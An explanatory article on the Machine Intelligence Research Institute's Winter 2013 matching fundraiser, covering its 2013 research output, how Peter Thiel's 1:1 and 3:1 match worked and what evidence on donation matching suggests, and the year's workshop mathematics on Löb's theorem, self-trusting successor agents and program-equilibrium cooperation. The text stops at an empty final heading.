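# MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge and its account of the year

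## What was the Winter 2013 Matching Challenge, and what did MIRI report in it?

The Winter 2013 Matching Challenge was a fundraising drive by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on making smarter-than-human AI turn out well for people. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, opened the drive with a post on MIRI's blog on 2 December 2013 and repeated the appeal on LessWrong, a discussion site that MIRI maintained, on 17 December. The investor Peter Thiel would match donations made by 15 January 2014, up to $250,000, with a higher rate for people making a first large gift.

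The rest of *MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge* (the winter post) describes MIRI's work since July, then briefly lists uses for new money. Muehlhauser wrote the post at the end of MIRI's first year as a research institute, and its account is hard to judge without knowing what MIRI had been before.

### From outreach to mathematics

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its official purpose, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. Much of its work in the following years served that purpose less directly. It ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of technology, from 2006 to 2012, and in 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, which also served as a recruiting ground. Thiel was a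 long-standing supporter by 2013. He had matched $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005–06 and joined the advisory board in February 2006, a few days before that drive ended. Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was running the organisation by November.

Then the institute gave up two of its three lines of work. Its training in clear thinking went to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which became a separate organisation. In December 2012 Singularity University, a teaching organisation, bought the Summit. The Singularity Institute told supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that most of the proceeds went into a fund for a future Friendly AI team and could not pay for daily operations. In its fundraising appeal that winter, MIRI looked back on twelve years of "movement-building" and declared the job done "Well Enough to Pivot to Research."

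The sale also meant that the institute had to change its name, since it had agreed to end the confusion with Singularity University. On 30 January, MIRI (2013) announced its new name and added that it suited a shift towards technical research.

Muehlhauser explained that shift in April, in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, after three months of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders. MIRI would do less public outreach and turn its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI, meaning an AI that has humane values and keeps its goals stable as it improves itself. Muehlhauser divided the open problems into philosophy and mathematics. Nobody could yet precisely state the philosophical problems, such as how to extrapolate human values. The mathematical ones included the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty that an agent reasoning by proof has in trusting a successor that uses the same proof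 system. MIRI hoped to turn the philosophical problems into mathematical ones over time, as Claude Shannon had done for information and Andrey Kolmogorov for complexity.

Muehlhauser doubted that more outreach would add much. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had also begun to do outreach, with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

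MIRI still had to decide which research to favour. It had traditionally done what it called strategic research, which studies how AI is likely to develop and what people can do now to improve the outcome. Muehlhauser valued such work when it was good but thought it hard to buy. Few people had the knowledge and judgment for it, and newcomers struggled to catch up because most of the existing analysis had not been written down clearly. Strategic research also tended to rest on assumptions that other academics did not share. Mathematicians, by contrast, can work on a clearly stated problem without caring whether it matters to the world. As evidence, Muehlhauser noted that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, had commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. This was only one example, but strategic papers on AI risk seldom got such attention. Muehlhauser also thought MIRI had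 an advantage in the subject because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop its technical side.

MIRI still gave strategic research a minority of its 2013 research budget, and Carl Shulman, a staff researcher, was to spend nearly the whole year on it. Muehlhauser was noncommittal about hiring mathematicians. MIRI would first use small workshops, at about $5,000 each, to learn which ways of producing the mathematics worked.

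### What MIRI did from July to December

The winter post's list of accomplishments begins with three research workshops, one of them MIRI's first in Europe, and talks at MIT and Harvard by Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Yudkowsky had also started explaining open problems in Friendly AI on Facebook, and more conventional write-ups were to follow. MIRI had published an ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, from a 2008 exchange of blog posts in which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over how suddenly AI might outgrow human control. MIRI still did a little outreach, holding a San Francisco launch party with the organisation Leverage Research for James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, which discusses MIRI's work at length.

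Most of the entries are blog posts. Nine are analyses of questions such as how well policy-makers would handle AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) and how far a mathematical proof can make a system safe. Fourteen are interviews with experts, including Greg Morrisett of Harvard on secure software and Stephen Hsu of Michigan State on the genetics of cognition. Another interview was with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had explained in 2012 why GiveWell did not plan to recommend MIRI.

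These counts are a poor guide to effort. Muehlhauser published a self-review, "2013 in Review", in instalments from that December. According to its research part, an interview takes a few hours of staff time, a short analysis 5 to 25 person-hours, and an in-depth analysis 10 to 60. Muehlhauser classes three of the nine analyses as in-depth. The fourteen interviews together may have taken no more work than one or two in-depth analyses.

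### The four papers

Katja Grace, a visiting fellow at MIRI, collected data on how fast algorithms improve, by which MIRI meant better performance on a fixed amount of computing hardware. This mattered because a mind made of software could improve as quickly as its algorithms do. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an "intelligence explosion" of self-improving AI might take about that long.

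Grace found that gains from better algorithms had been 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from better hardware, and that they mostly came in small steps, making progress fairly smooth over the years. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo rating points a year for four decades. Hardware seemed to account for about half of that, so algorithms contributed about as much as hardware, which is the top of the range. Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades. In competitions, programs that solve logical satisfiability puzzles had gained 5 to 15 percent a year. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation problem, had doubled in speed every year, but Grace warned that people had singled them out after the fact because they had improved so much. Grace trusted competitions more than such retrospective accounts.

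A larger gap is that Grace could mostly measure results, not the effort behind them. Forecasting an intelligence explosion requires knowing how much extra progress extra researchers bring, and these data provide little evidence on that. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, also later cautioned that the figures took no account of developments after 2013, and that progress in machine learning in particular had sped up by 2017.

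In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, published in *Global Policy*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) asked whether and when parents could use genetic information to select embryos for intelligence, and how that would affect society. They expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years, although large effects could build up over several generations. They added that combining it with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could bring very large changes, if that technology worked in humans.

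Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom also helped write *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute that models an AI race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

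Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against this, it had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, and in that case it now carries the extra risk ε. Gain and loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = μ / (*en*),

or full safety if that number is 1 or more. With two teams, maximal enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is therefore 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams feel only half as much enmity, it falls to zero.

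The three researchers were surprised by how knowledge affects the risk. If teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the formulas give a risk of about 67 percent for the same two-team case. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to go faster, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut corners to stay ahead. The model is deliberately simple. It assumes equal enmity between all teams and certainty about how well precautions work, so the percentages are only illustrations. Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

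MIRI released the fourth paper, *Predicting AGI* (2013), on 1 December, the day before the winter post. In it, Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI research associate, and Alex Mennen, a Berkeley student, asked when researchers would first have a clear path to AGI, rather than when AGI would arrive. They compared this to predicting when an aircraft starts to taxi, not when it takes off.

They proposed a Pareto distribution for that waiting time, in which the chance of waiting longer than *t* shrinks as a power of *t*: P(*T* > *t*) = (*t*₀/*t*)^α for any *t* above a starting value *t*₀. This distribution puts much of its probability in the near future and spreads the rest over a very long tail. If α is 1, for instance, a wait that has already lasted fifty years has an even chance of lasting fifty more and a one-in-six chance of ending within ten. A bell curve of moderate width centred on the same date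 would give those ten years almost no probability. Fallenstein and Mennen therefore concluded that planners should put much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a normal distribution with the same median would suggest, and MIRI quoted this conclusion in its announcement. They defended their choice of distribution with dimensional analysis and with Laplace's rule of succession, a classical way of estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. Both are general arguments about reasoning from ignorance, so anyone who thinks there is good evidence on the pace of AI research has less reason to accept the distribution.

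### The summer list beside the winter list

Two of the four papers contain equations, but none of the four is Friendly AI mathematics. In his self-review, Muehlhauser classed them all as strategic and expository research ("expository" work explains earlier results). They were the only new papers in the winter post, though MIRI had declared mathematics its priority for the year. This is partly because Shulman, who co-wrote two of them, was to spend the year on strategy under the April plan.

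Muehlhauser's previous appeal, *MIRI's 2013 Summer Matching Challenge* (the summer post), covers the first half of the year, including the mathematical papers. MIRI published it on its blog on 8 July. One of the papers is about tiling agents, which build successors with the same goals and standards, generation after generation.

| | Summer post | Winter post |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic or expository papers, by Muehlhauser's classification | *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*; *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* | *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*; *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*; *Racing to the Precipice*; *Predicting AGI* |
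| Papers on logic and decision theory | *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*; *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*; *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*; *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* | None |
| Blog analyses | 6 | 9 |
| Expert interviews | 3 | 14, including the same 3 |
| Ebook | *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* | *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* |
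| Events | None | Three workshops, talks at MIT and Harvard, a book launch |
| Organisation | New name, website and offices | None |

Someone who read only the winter post could take MIRI for a think tank on the future of AI, whereas in the summer post it seems more like a small mathematics group. In the second half of the year, the mathematics appears mainly in workshops and Yudkowsky's problems on Facebook, and workshops take time to lead to papers. Some donors evidently had the whole year in mind. One who had just mailed a cheque for $10,000 praised the workshops in a comment under the winter post, citing as an example the probabilistic logic paper, which is on the summer list.

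The categories also overlap. Yudkowsky had labelled *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* an open problem in Friendly AI, but Muehlhauser counted it as strategy.

The interviews with James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Nick Beckstead were probably repeated because of timing. *Greetings from the Executive Director* (Muehlhauser, 2013), a newsletter of 11 July, listed nearly the same achievements as the summer post but no interviews. The three interviews most likely came out between the launch on the blog and the LessWrong version about two weeks later. Both counts would then be fair, but adding them together would count these three interviews twice.

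### What MIRI wanted the money for

The winter post covers half a year. Muehlhauser gives no budget for 2014 in it and no fundraising target for the year, so donors could not tell from the post how much MIRI needed or how it would divide the money. They could read four intended uses:

- MIRI would hire Friendly AI researchers whom it had identified through the workshops, as they became available for full-time work.
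- It would run more workshops, the next from 14 December, to make progress on the research, introduce newcomers to the open problems and find people to hire.
- It would describe more open problems. Yudkowsky would explain them quickly on Facebook, and others would then work with him on more structured versions.
- It would improve what Muehlhauser called "humanity's strategic understanding" of superintelligence. This meant more interviews and analyses, a reader's guide to Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, and an introductory ebook with the working title *Smarter Than Us*.

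## How did the matching offer work, and did it bring in new money?

In a matching drive, a large donor promises to add to other people's gifts, usually up to a limit. In MIRI's drive, Thiel would add one dollar for every dollar most people gave, and three for every dollar from "new large donors." These were people who had previously given MIRI less than $5,000 in total and who now gave or pledged at least that much. Thiel would pay no more than $250,000 in all.

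MIRI made the $5,000 mark easier to reach. A donor could pledge six monthly payments of $834, and Thiel would match the whole pledge. Bitcoin and XRP, the currency of the Ripple payment network, counted at their market value on the day of the gift, and both had recently jumped in price. Employer matching funds counted too, so if a donor gave $2,500 and their employer matched it, Thiel would add $15,000. MIRI would then receive $20,000, eight times the donor's own gift.

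Under this rule, a new donor who gave $4,999 would draw $4,999 from Thiel, while one who gave $5,000 would draw $15,000. The higher rate was thus mainly an incentive for people who could already imagine giving a few thousand dollars. Economists describe such offers as a change in the price of giving, which is what a donor pays to get one dollar to the charity. If the matching donor adds *m* dollars to each dollar given, the price is 1/(1 + *m*) dollars, or 50 cents at 1:1 and 25 cents at 3:1.

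### An early finish on less money

MIRI expected to use up Thiel's $250,000 only if many gifts came in at the higher rate. It used up the full amount by 26 December, three weeks early. In *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013), Muehlhauser counted ten new large donors, an unusually high number, and credited the 3:1 rate for the speed.

Some of that speed is simple arithmetic. Muehlhauser did not say there how much the donors themselves had given, but the terms set limits on it. Let *L* be the money that Thiel matched at 3:1 and *M* the money he matched at 1:1. Thiel paid out the full amount, so

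3*L* + *M* = $250,000,

and the donors gave

*L* + *M* = $250,000 − 2*L*.

Ten gifts of at least $5,000 make *L* at least $50,000, which was enough to use up three-fifths of Thiel's money. *L* cannot be more than a third of his money, or about $83,000. By this calculation, donors and their employers gave or pledged between about $83,000 and $150,000, and the drive raised about $333,000 to $400,000 in all. Had Thiel matched every gift at 1:1, donors would have needed to give $250,000 to use up his money, and the total would have been $500,000.

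The early finish is therefore weak evidence that donors were unusually generous. In the summer drive, several major donors matched gifts at 1:1 up to $200,000, according to MIRI's summer post, so other donors had to give the full $200,000. MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013) describes how MIRI announced on Facebook, a few hours before the deadline, that it was $555 short, and Benjamin Hoffman gave that sum eight minutes later. Donors gave about $5,300 a day over the summer drive. In the winter they gave somewhere between $3,500 and $6,300 a day, in a month when many Americans give to claim the year's tax deduction.

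MIRI returned to a plain 1:1 match in both of its 2014 drives, the *2014 summer matching challenge* (2014) and the December appeal.

| Drive | Source of the match | Rate | Limit of the match | Donor money needed to use it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2013 | Several major donors | 1:1 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Winter 2013 | Thiel | 1:1, or 3:1 for new large donors | $250,000 | About $83,000 to $150,000 (calculated) |
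| Summer 2014 | Several major donors | 1:1 | $200,000 | $200,000, from 116 donors |
| Winter 2014 | Thiel | 1:1 | $100,000 | $100,000, from 83 donors |

Finishing early also left MIRI without a match for the last days of the tax year and the first half of January. MIRI did not try to keep the drive going, and told supporters who were choosing between it and CFAR that they should now give to CFAR's own fundraiser. Shortly before MIRI finished, a LessWrong commenter noted that CFAR had raised only about $8,000. Another commenter, who usually gave only to MIRI, sent CFAR $1,000 instead.

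### Would Thiel have given the money anyway?

MIRI told donors that they could "double or quadruple" their impact. This was true only if Thiel would otherwise have kept the matching money or spent it on something less useful.

GiveWell had declined to offer matching for this reason. In *Why you shouldn't let "donation matching" affect your giving* (2011), GiveWell's Karnofsky explained that some donors planning six-figure gifts to its top charities would almost certainly have agreed to call them matches. But they were going to give regardless, so he thought advertising a match would be dishonest, and he guessed that most matching offers were illusory in this way. He also had doubts about real matches. A funder who holds back money unless others give is using it to steer them, perhaps away from the charity they think best, and donors who go along with this encourage more of it.

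The comments below the post include an example from MIRI's past. Guy Srinivasan had put money into an earlier matching fund for the Singularity Institute and declared that he would spend any unmatched part of it on partying. This made the match real, but Karnofsky replied that it sounded like extortion.

Thiel made no such threat in public. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists $250,000 from him for the fundraising year from March 2013 to February 2014, exactly the limit of the match. He promised $250,000 again the following winter, and this time MIRI (2014) disclosed that $150,000 was unconditional and $100,000 depended on other donors matching it. The winter 2013 post gave no such breakdown. The repeated sum suggests that Thiel had a yearly amount in mind, and that MIRI would have received at least part of it without a drive. But he had also offered a special rate for new large donors, which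 makes most sense if he wanted his money to bring in new supporters, and MIRI had warned that some of the money might go unused.

If Thiel would have given the full amount anyway, the only new money from the drive was what other people gave because of the offer. That is at most the $83,000 to $150,000 they gave in total.

Even if every dollar from Thiel depended on other gifts, the limit on his match complicates the promise to donors, because one more gift drew nothing extra from him once enough others were going to use up his money. A $5,000 gift at 3:1 took $15,000 that others could have claimed in the remaining three weeks. Donors in early December could hardly have known this, since Muehlhauser himself did not expect the drive to finish so quickly.

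### Would the donors have given anyway?

MIRI researcher Carl Shulman argued for Thiel's design on 4 December in a comment on GiveWell's *Good Ventures matching gift to GiveDirectly and grants to top charities*, which announced that the foundation Good Ventures would match up to $5 million in gifts to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. Shulman argued that if a match is meant to attract new donors, money spent matching gifts from committed donors is wasted, and that Thiel's higher rate was a more direct way to pay for new donors. He thought the details needed testing, however, because people who came to expect such offers might delay giving until they could afford a large gift.

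One donor on LessWrong did the reverse, and wrote of having "borrowed" from their own expected future gifts to give $5,000 at once. MIRI confirmed that the gift qualified. The offer clearly changed what this donor did, but some of the money may have come out of later years' gifts. Another commenter, who had taken a job in Silicon Valley to earn money for MIRI, gave $10,000 and would probably have given it anyway. The donor who had praised the workshops sent a cheque without expecting to qualify for the higher rate. These are only a few donors who chose to write about their gifts, but they responded to the same offer in different ways.

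Field experiments give better evidence on matching in general. Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, sent fundraising letters to about 50,000 past donors to an American civil liberties group. A third of them, chosen at random, received a letter with no match offer. The others read that a fellow member would match their gifts at 1:1, 2:1 or 3:1. Offering a match raised the share who gave from 1.8 to 2.2 percent, and the money raised per letter by 19 percent, not counting the match itself. Raising the match rate above 1:1 had no clear further effect. The letters brought in 94 cents each at 1:1, $1.03 at 2:1 and 94 cents at 3:1, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

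Later research mostly supports this. Epperson and Reif (2019), in *Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions*, reviewed the experiments and found that in the field, match rates above 1:1 had not raised donors' own giving any further overall, though some groups, such as women, might respond. In one of the studies, a German bus company offered to match its customers' payments for carbon offsets. A 1:1 match led more customers to pay, but a 3:1 match had no larger effect.

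The size of the basic effect is less certain. *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025, revised July 2026) combined 137 estimates from 26 papers on matching and on rebates, which refund part of a gift. On average, each percentage-point cut in the price of giving raised donors' own contributions by about half a percent. A 1:1 match halves the price, so it would raise contributions by about a quarter, or about a seventh after the paper's correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results. Individual studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find a decrease.

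None of this directly tests Thiel's offer. Karlan and List left out anyone who had ever given more than $1,000, and the people who responded gave about $45 on average. They also applied each matching rate to gifts of any size, whereas Thiel paid 3:1 only on gifts of $5,000 or more. A threshold like that can lead someone to give $5,000 instead of $2,000, even if the rate itself has little effect. Clochard and colleagues excluded matches with thresholds from their analysis.

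Steffen Huck, an economist who has run several large fundraising experiments, favours thresholds if a charity must match at all. Adena and Huck (2022) explain in *Personalized fundraising* that an ordinary match draws in small gifts but can lead people who would have given anyway to give less, since the match makes up the difference. They tested a match that applied only above a threshold set for each donor. MIRI's $5,000 rule also rewarded people for giving more than before, but it set one threshold for everyone, and Thiel still matched smaller gifts at 1:1.

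Huck mainly advises charities to announce that a large donor has already given. *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match* reports that in experiments with the Bavarian State Opera, this nearly doubled revenue compared with a standard letter. Matching brought in slightly more donors than the announcement but less money. *The Impact of Alternative Fundraising Schemes on Charitable Giving in Germany*, J-PAL's summary of one of these experiments, puts the average gift at €101 when the opera offered to add half of each donation and €92 when it offered to add the full amount. Both were lower than when it only announced the large gift. Epperson and Reif consider the evidence across studies less clear-cut. Still, MIRI might have done about as well by announcing that Thiel had given $250,000.

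The best evidence that the offer had an effect is the ten new large donors, because the 3:1 rate was aimed at such donors and MIRI seldom gained so many. But there was no comparison group, and these donors may have had other reasons to give. Bitcoin had made some supporters richer, and MIRI had just spent its first year on research. The offer probably brought in some new money, but at most about $83,000 of it can have come from new large donors at the higher rate.

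GiveWell later came around to matching for a similar purpose. It offered new donors who had heard about it on podcasts a 1:1 match of up to $1,000 each, partly to measure how well its advertisements worked. Jeff Kaufman still objected, in *GiveWell Donation Matching*, that although GiveWell checked its matching donors' past giving, it was essentially taking their word that they would not have given otherwise.

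### Where MIRI's money came from

The income Muehlhauser lists for MIRI's fundraising year adds up to about $1.66 million, and the winter drive accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of that.

The largest gift was $525,000 in XRP from Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of Ripple. Thiel gave $250,000, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $100,000. Together, these three people gave more than half of the total. Other individuals and their employers gave $690,000, and the remainder was mostly donated services. MIRI received no grants, and had only begun applying for them in late 2013.

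The value of McCaleb's gift was uncertain because Muehlhauser had counted the XRP at its price on the day, and the price fluctuated widely. It later rose, and by late March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of its XRP for roughly $227,000. At that rate, all of it would have brought in about $900,000.

Muehlhauser said donations had grown about 75 percent from 2012 but warned against drawing strong conclusions from the figure, because MIRI no longer sold Singularity Summit tickets, which some supporters had bought instead of donating, and some of its former donors now gave to CFAR.

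MIRI also asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had found the organization and why they gave. Of the about 35 who answered, nearly all said they thought its mission was highly important, and about half also mentioned the new technical research and its results. Muehlhauser did not list matching among the donors' reasons, although people do not always know why they give.

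Twenty-one of them first found MIRI through Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or its predecessor, Overcoming Bias. Four found it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan novel. MIRI still found it very hard to win donors who had not already spent time with such ideas, so the new large donors that winter were probably existing sympathisers who decided to give more. Muehlhauser planned to keep looking for donors in the same circles, and to introduce other new contacts to those circles before asking them for money. He also planned to spend more of his own time on fundraising, because MIRI wanted to raise $1.7 million the following year.

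## What did MIRI's mathematical research achieve in 2013?

Most of the technical research that attracted some of these donors came from five workshops MIRI held between April and December. The winter post counts only three of them, because the April workshop was too early to be included and the December one began twelve days after the post appeared.

### The five workshops

The model was a one-week experiment in November 2012, in which four researchers found the core of the probabilistic logic paper.

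| Workshop | Participants | Length | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 12 | Three weeks | As many open problems as possible | Progress on probabilistic logic, robust cooperation and the Löbian obstacle |
| July | 8 | One week | Logical omniscience, self-reflective agents | A result that Abram Demski described in a blog post |
| September | 11 | One week | Decision theory | New toy problems, some progress on formalising "updateless" decision theory |
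| November (Oxford) | 11 | One week | As in July | Groundwork for December |
| December | 13 | One week | As in July | Seven technical reports |

Logical omniscience is the assumption that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it believes. No real reasoner does, so a theory of realistic agents must explain how to be unsure about unproved mathematical statements. In updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, instead of recalculating the best action after each observation.

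Thirty-five different researchers filled the 55 places at the five workshops. Fifteen had a PhD, nine of them in mathematics, but only three held a university post of assistant professor or above. Another seven people came for the first day only. MIRI received 227 serious applications from June onwards, and 23 of the applicants attended in 2013. About half of those 23 had been little known or unknown to MIRI.

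### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's paper on tiling agents starts with an AI that takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. The proof must be in a theory *T*, a set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic. The AI then tries to build a successor that is faster or cleverer but follows the same rule.

Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent must first prove that everything the successor does will be safe. It can read the successor's program and see that the successor will take an action only after proving in *T* that the action is safe. What it needs to conclude is that the action really is safe. Writing □φ for "*T* proves φ", it needs

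□φ → φ

for every statement φ that the successor might prove. This looks harmless, since it only expresses that *T* is reliable. But Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, rules it out: if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* already proves φ.

Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that *T* proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to *T* as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that *T* does not prove φ, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. Since adding "not φ" to *T* leads to a contradiction, *T* proves φ.

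The agent can thus endorse a particular conclusion of its successor only by proving that conclusion itself. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) illustrates this with a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The machine knows exactly how the assistant reasons, but it still has to check each reported proof line by line, which defeats the purpose of building something smarter than itself.

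One remedy is for each agent to use a stronger theory than its successor. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each *T*ₙ₊₁ consist of *T*ₙ plus the assumption that whatever *T*ₙ proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₃ can approve a successor that uses *T*₂, which can approve one that uses *T*₁, and so on until the chain ends at *T*₀. An AI that started with *T*₁₀₀₀ and rewrote itself once a day would approve its last rewrite in less than three years. Combining all these theories into one does not remove the limit, because an agent that uses the combined theory can approve a successor that uses any single *T*ₙ, but not one that uses the combined theory itself. The number of rewrites after that is still finite. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, even though the system is supposed to be improving.

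### What the partial solutions gain and lose

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe two ways to continue the chain. One, the "infinite waterfall", goes back to Yudkowsky's unpublished work before 2010. It uses an endless sequence of theories, each proving the next reliable, so there is no last successor.

Yudkowsky's December report, *The Procrastination Paradox*, showed the problem with such complete trust. Suppose an agent has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button, but may leave it for now if it can prove that this will happen. The agent builds a successor that follows the same rule. It reasons that the successor will either press the button or prove that somebody will, and that whatever the successor proves is true. It concludes that it can safely leave the button alone. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, even though the theories have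 proved that somebody will.

In another December report, Fallenstein avoided this problem by requiring less trust. The report gives an infinite sequence of sound theories, meaning theories that prove only truths, in which each theory proves merely that the next is consistent. Consistency is enough to trust a proof that "at no step does a disaster happen". If that claim were false, the theory that proved it could also find the step at which the disaster happens by a finite calculation, and would contradict itself. But a consistent theory can prove that an event will eventually happen when it never does. An agent of this kind could therefore trust its successor's proof that the successor will never do a certain thing, but not its proof that it will eventually do something.

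Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism", which made progress at the April workshop, lets every generation use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and the agent tries to guarantee safety for κ more steps. When a successor proves something about κ, the agent may conclude the same thing about κ − 1. Because the theory never fixes κ, the successor doesn't need a weaker theory. However, the guarantee covers only a finite, unknown number of steps. A third report by Fallenstein dealt with a version of the method in which mathematical strength still decreases.

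Both methods are for agents that act on proofs, but a real AI would have to act on uncertain evidence. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff sketched only a crude extension to probabilities and did not determine the right rule for agents that act on uncertain evidence.

Weaver, a mathematician who gave a tutorial on the first day of the December workshop, tried changing the rule for action instead. If a proof of φ permits an action, a proof that φ is provable (□φ) could permit it too. The machine could then act on its assistant's reports. But it might prove "either φ is true or φ is provable" without being able to prove either half, and then it still couldn't act.

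A similar difficulty arises with general statements. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether a theory could prove a general statement whenever it proves that each case of the statement is provable. Weaver showed that no consistent theory containing arithmetic can. Take the statement "number *n* does not encode a proof that 0 = 1". For each *n*, either this is true and a mechanical check proves it, or it is false, in which case the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. The theory can carry out this argument itself, so it can prove that every case is provable. If it could then prove the general statement, it would prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem.

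Weaver's own proposal adds the notion of an "assertible" statement, one that has a perfect rational justification. The resulting theory can prove that all its theorems are assertible, but it does not allow the step from "φ is assertible" to φ. The machine therefore has a principled reason to act on statements it has shown to be provable, but it still cannot infer φ from "φ is provable".

### Probabilistic logic

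*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, takes up a related limit. Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that no consistent theory of arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences, because one could then write a sentence that calls itself false. The paper replaces truth with probability. An agent assigns a probability *P* to every sentence, including sentences about *P*, and the paper proves that *P* can obey the rule

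if *a* < *P*(φ) < *b*, then *P*("*a* < *P*(φ) < *b*") = 1

for every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*. The agent knows its own probabilities as precisely as it likes, but never exactly, and this small gap is enough to avoid a contradiction. Take a sentence *G* that states that its own probability is below 1. If that were so, the agent would be certain of it and hence certain of *G*, so *G* would have probability 1 after all. *G* must therefore have probability 1. The agent then believes that this probability is below 1 but above 0.9, 0.99 and any other number below 1 that one might name, which the rule permits. The proof shows that a suitable *P* exists without giving a practical way to compute it. MIRI regarded the result as one possible route to tiling agents, not as a solution.

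### Robust cooperation

Löb's theorem helps rather than hinders in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Patrick LaVictoire, Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff and Yudkowsky. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the paper, the players are programs that can read each other's source code. Earlier researchers had noted that a program could safely cooperate with an exact copy of itself, but that program would defect against a copy with one extra blank line. The paper's FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

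Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains why two FairBots cooperate even though each must first find a proof that the other will. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If there is a proof of φ, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate, so φ will be true. Arithmetic can prove this implication, □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem it also proves φ. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate. As long as arithmetic proves only truths about the programs, no opponent can defect against FairBot while it cooperates.

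FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could gain by defecting. The paper's PrudentBot defects against that program but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. Both programs search through proofs of unlimited length, which no computer can do, but Andrew Critch later showed that a FairBot with a high enough limit on proof length still cooperates with its copy.

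### The December reports

MIRI released seven short reports from the December workshop, including the three on endless trust and parametric polymorphism. Nate Soares described another construction in *Fallenstein's Monster*, and Jeremy Hahn examined scientific induction (learning general laws from instances) in probabilistic logic. Nisan Stiennon showed that theories whose definitions refer to themselves in this way are well-defined.

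Fallenstein's remaining report concerns the "5-and-10 problem". An agent chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar note by proving what would follow from each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, it takes the five. What it proved is then true, but only because it never took the ten. Self-reference of the kind in Löb's theorem can make such a proof possible.

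Several of the reports build on the July and November workshops, so those slower meetings did contribute. Much of the December work showed where the year's earlier solutions failed, which is normal progress in mathematics but harder to present in a fundraising post.

### How good was the work?

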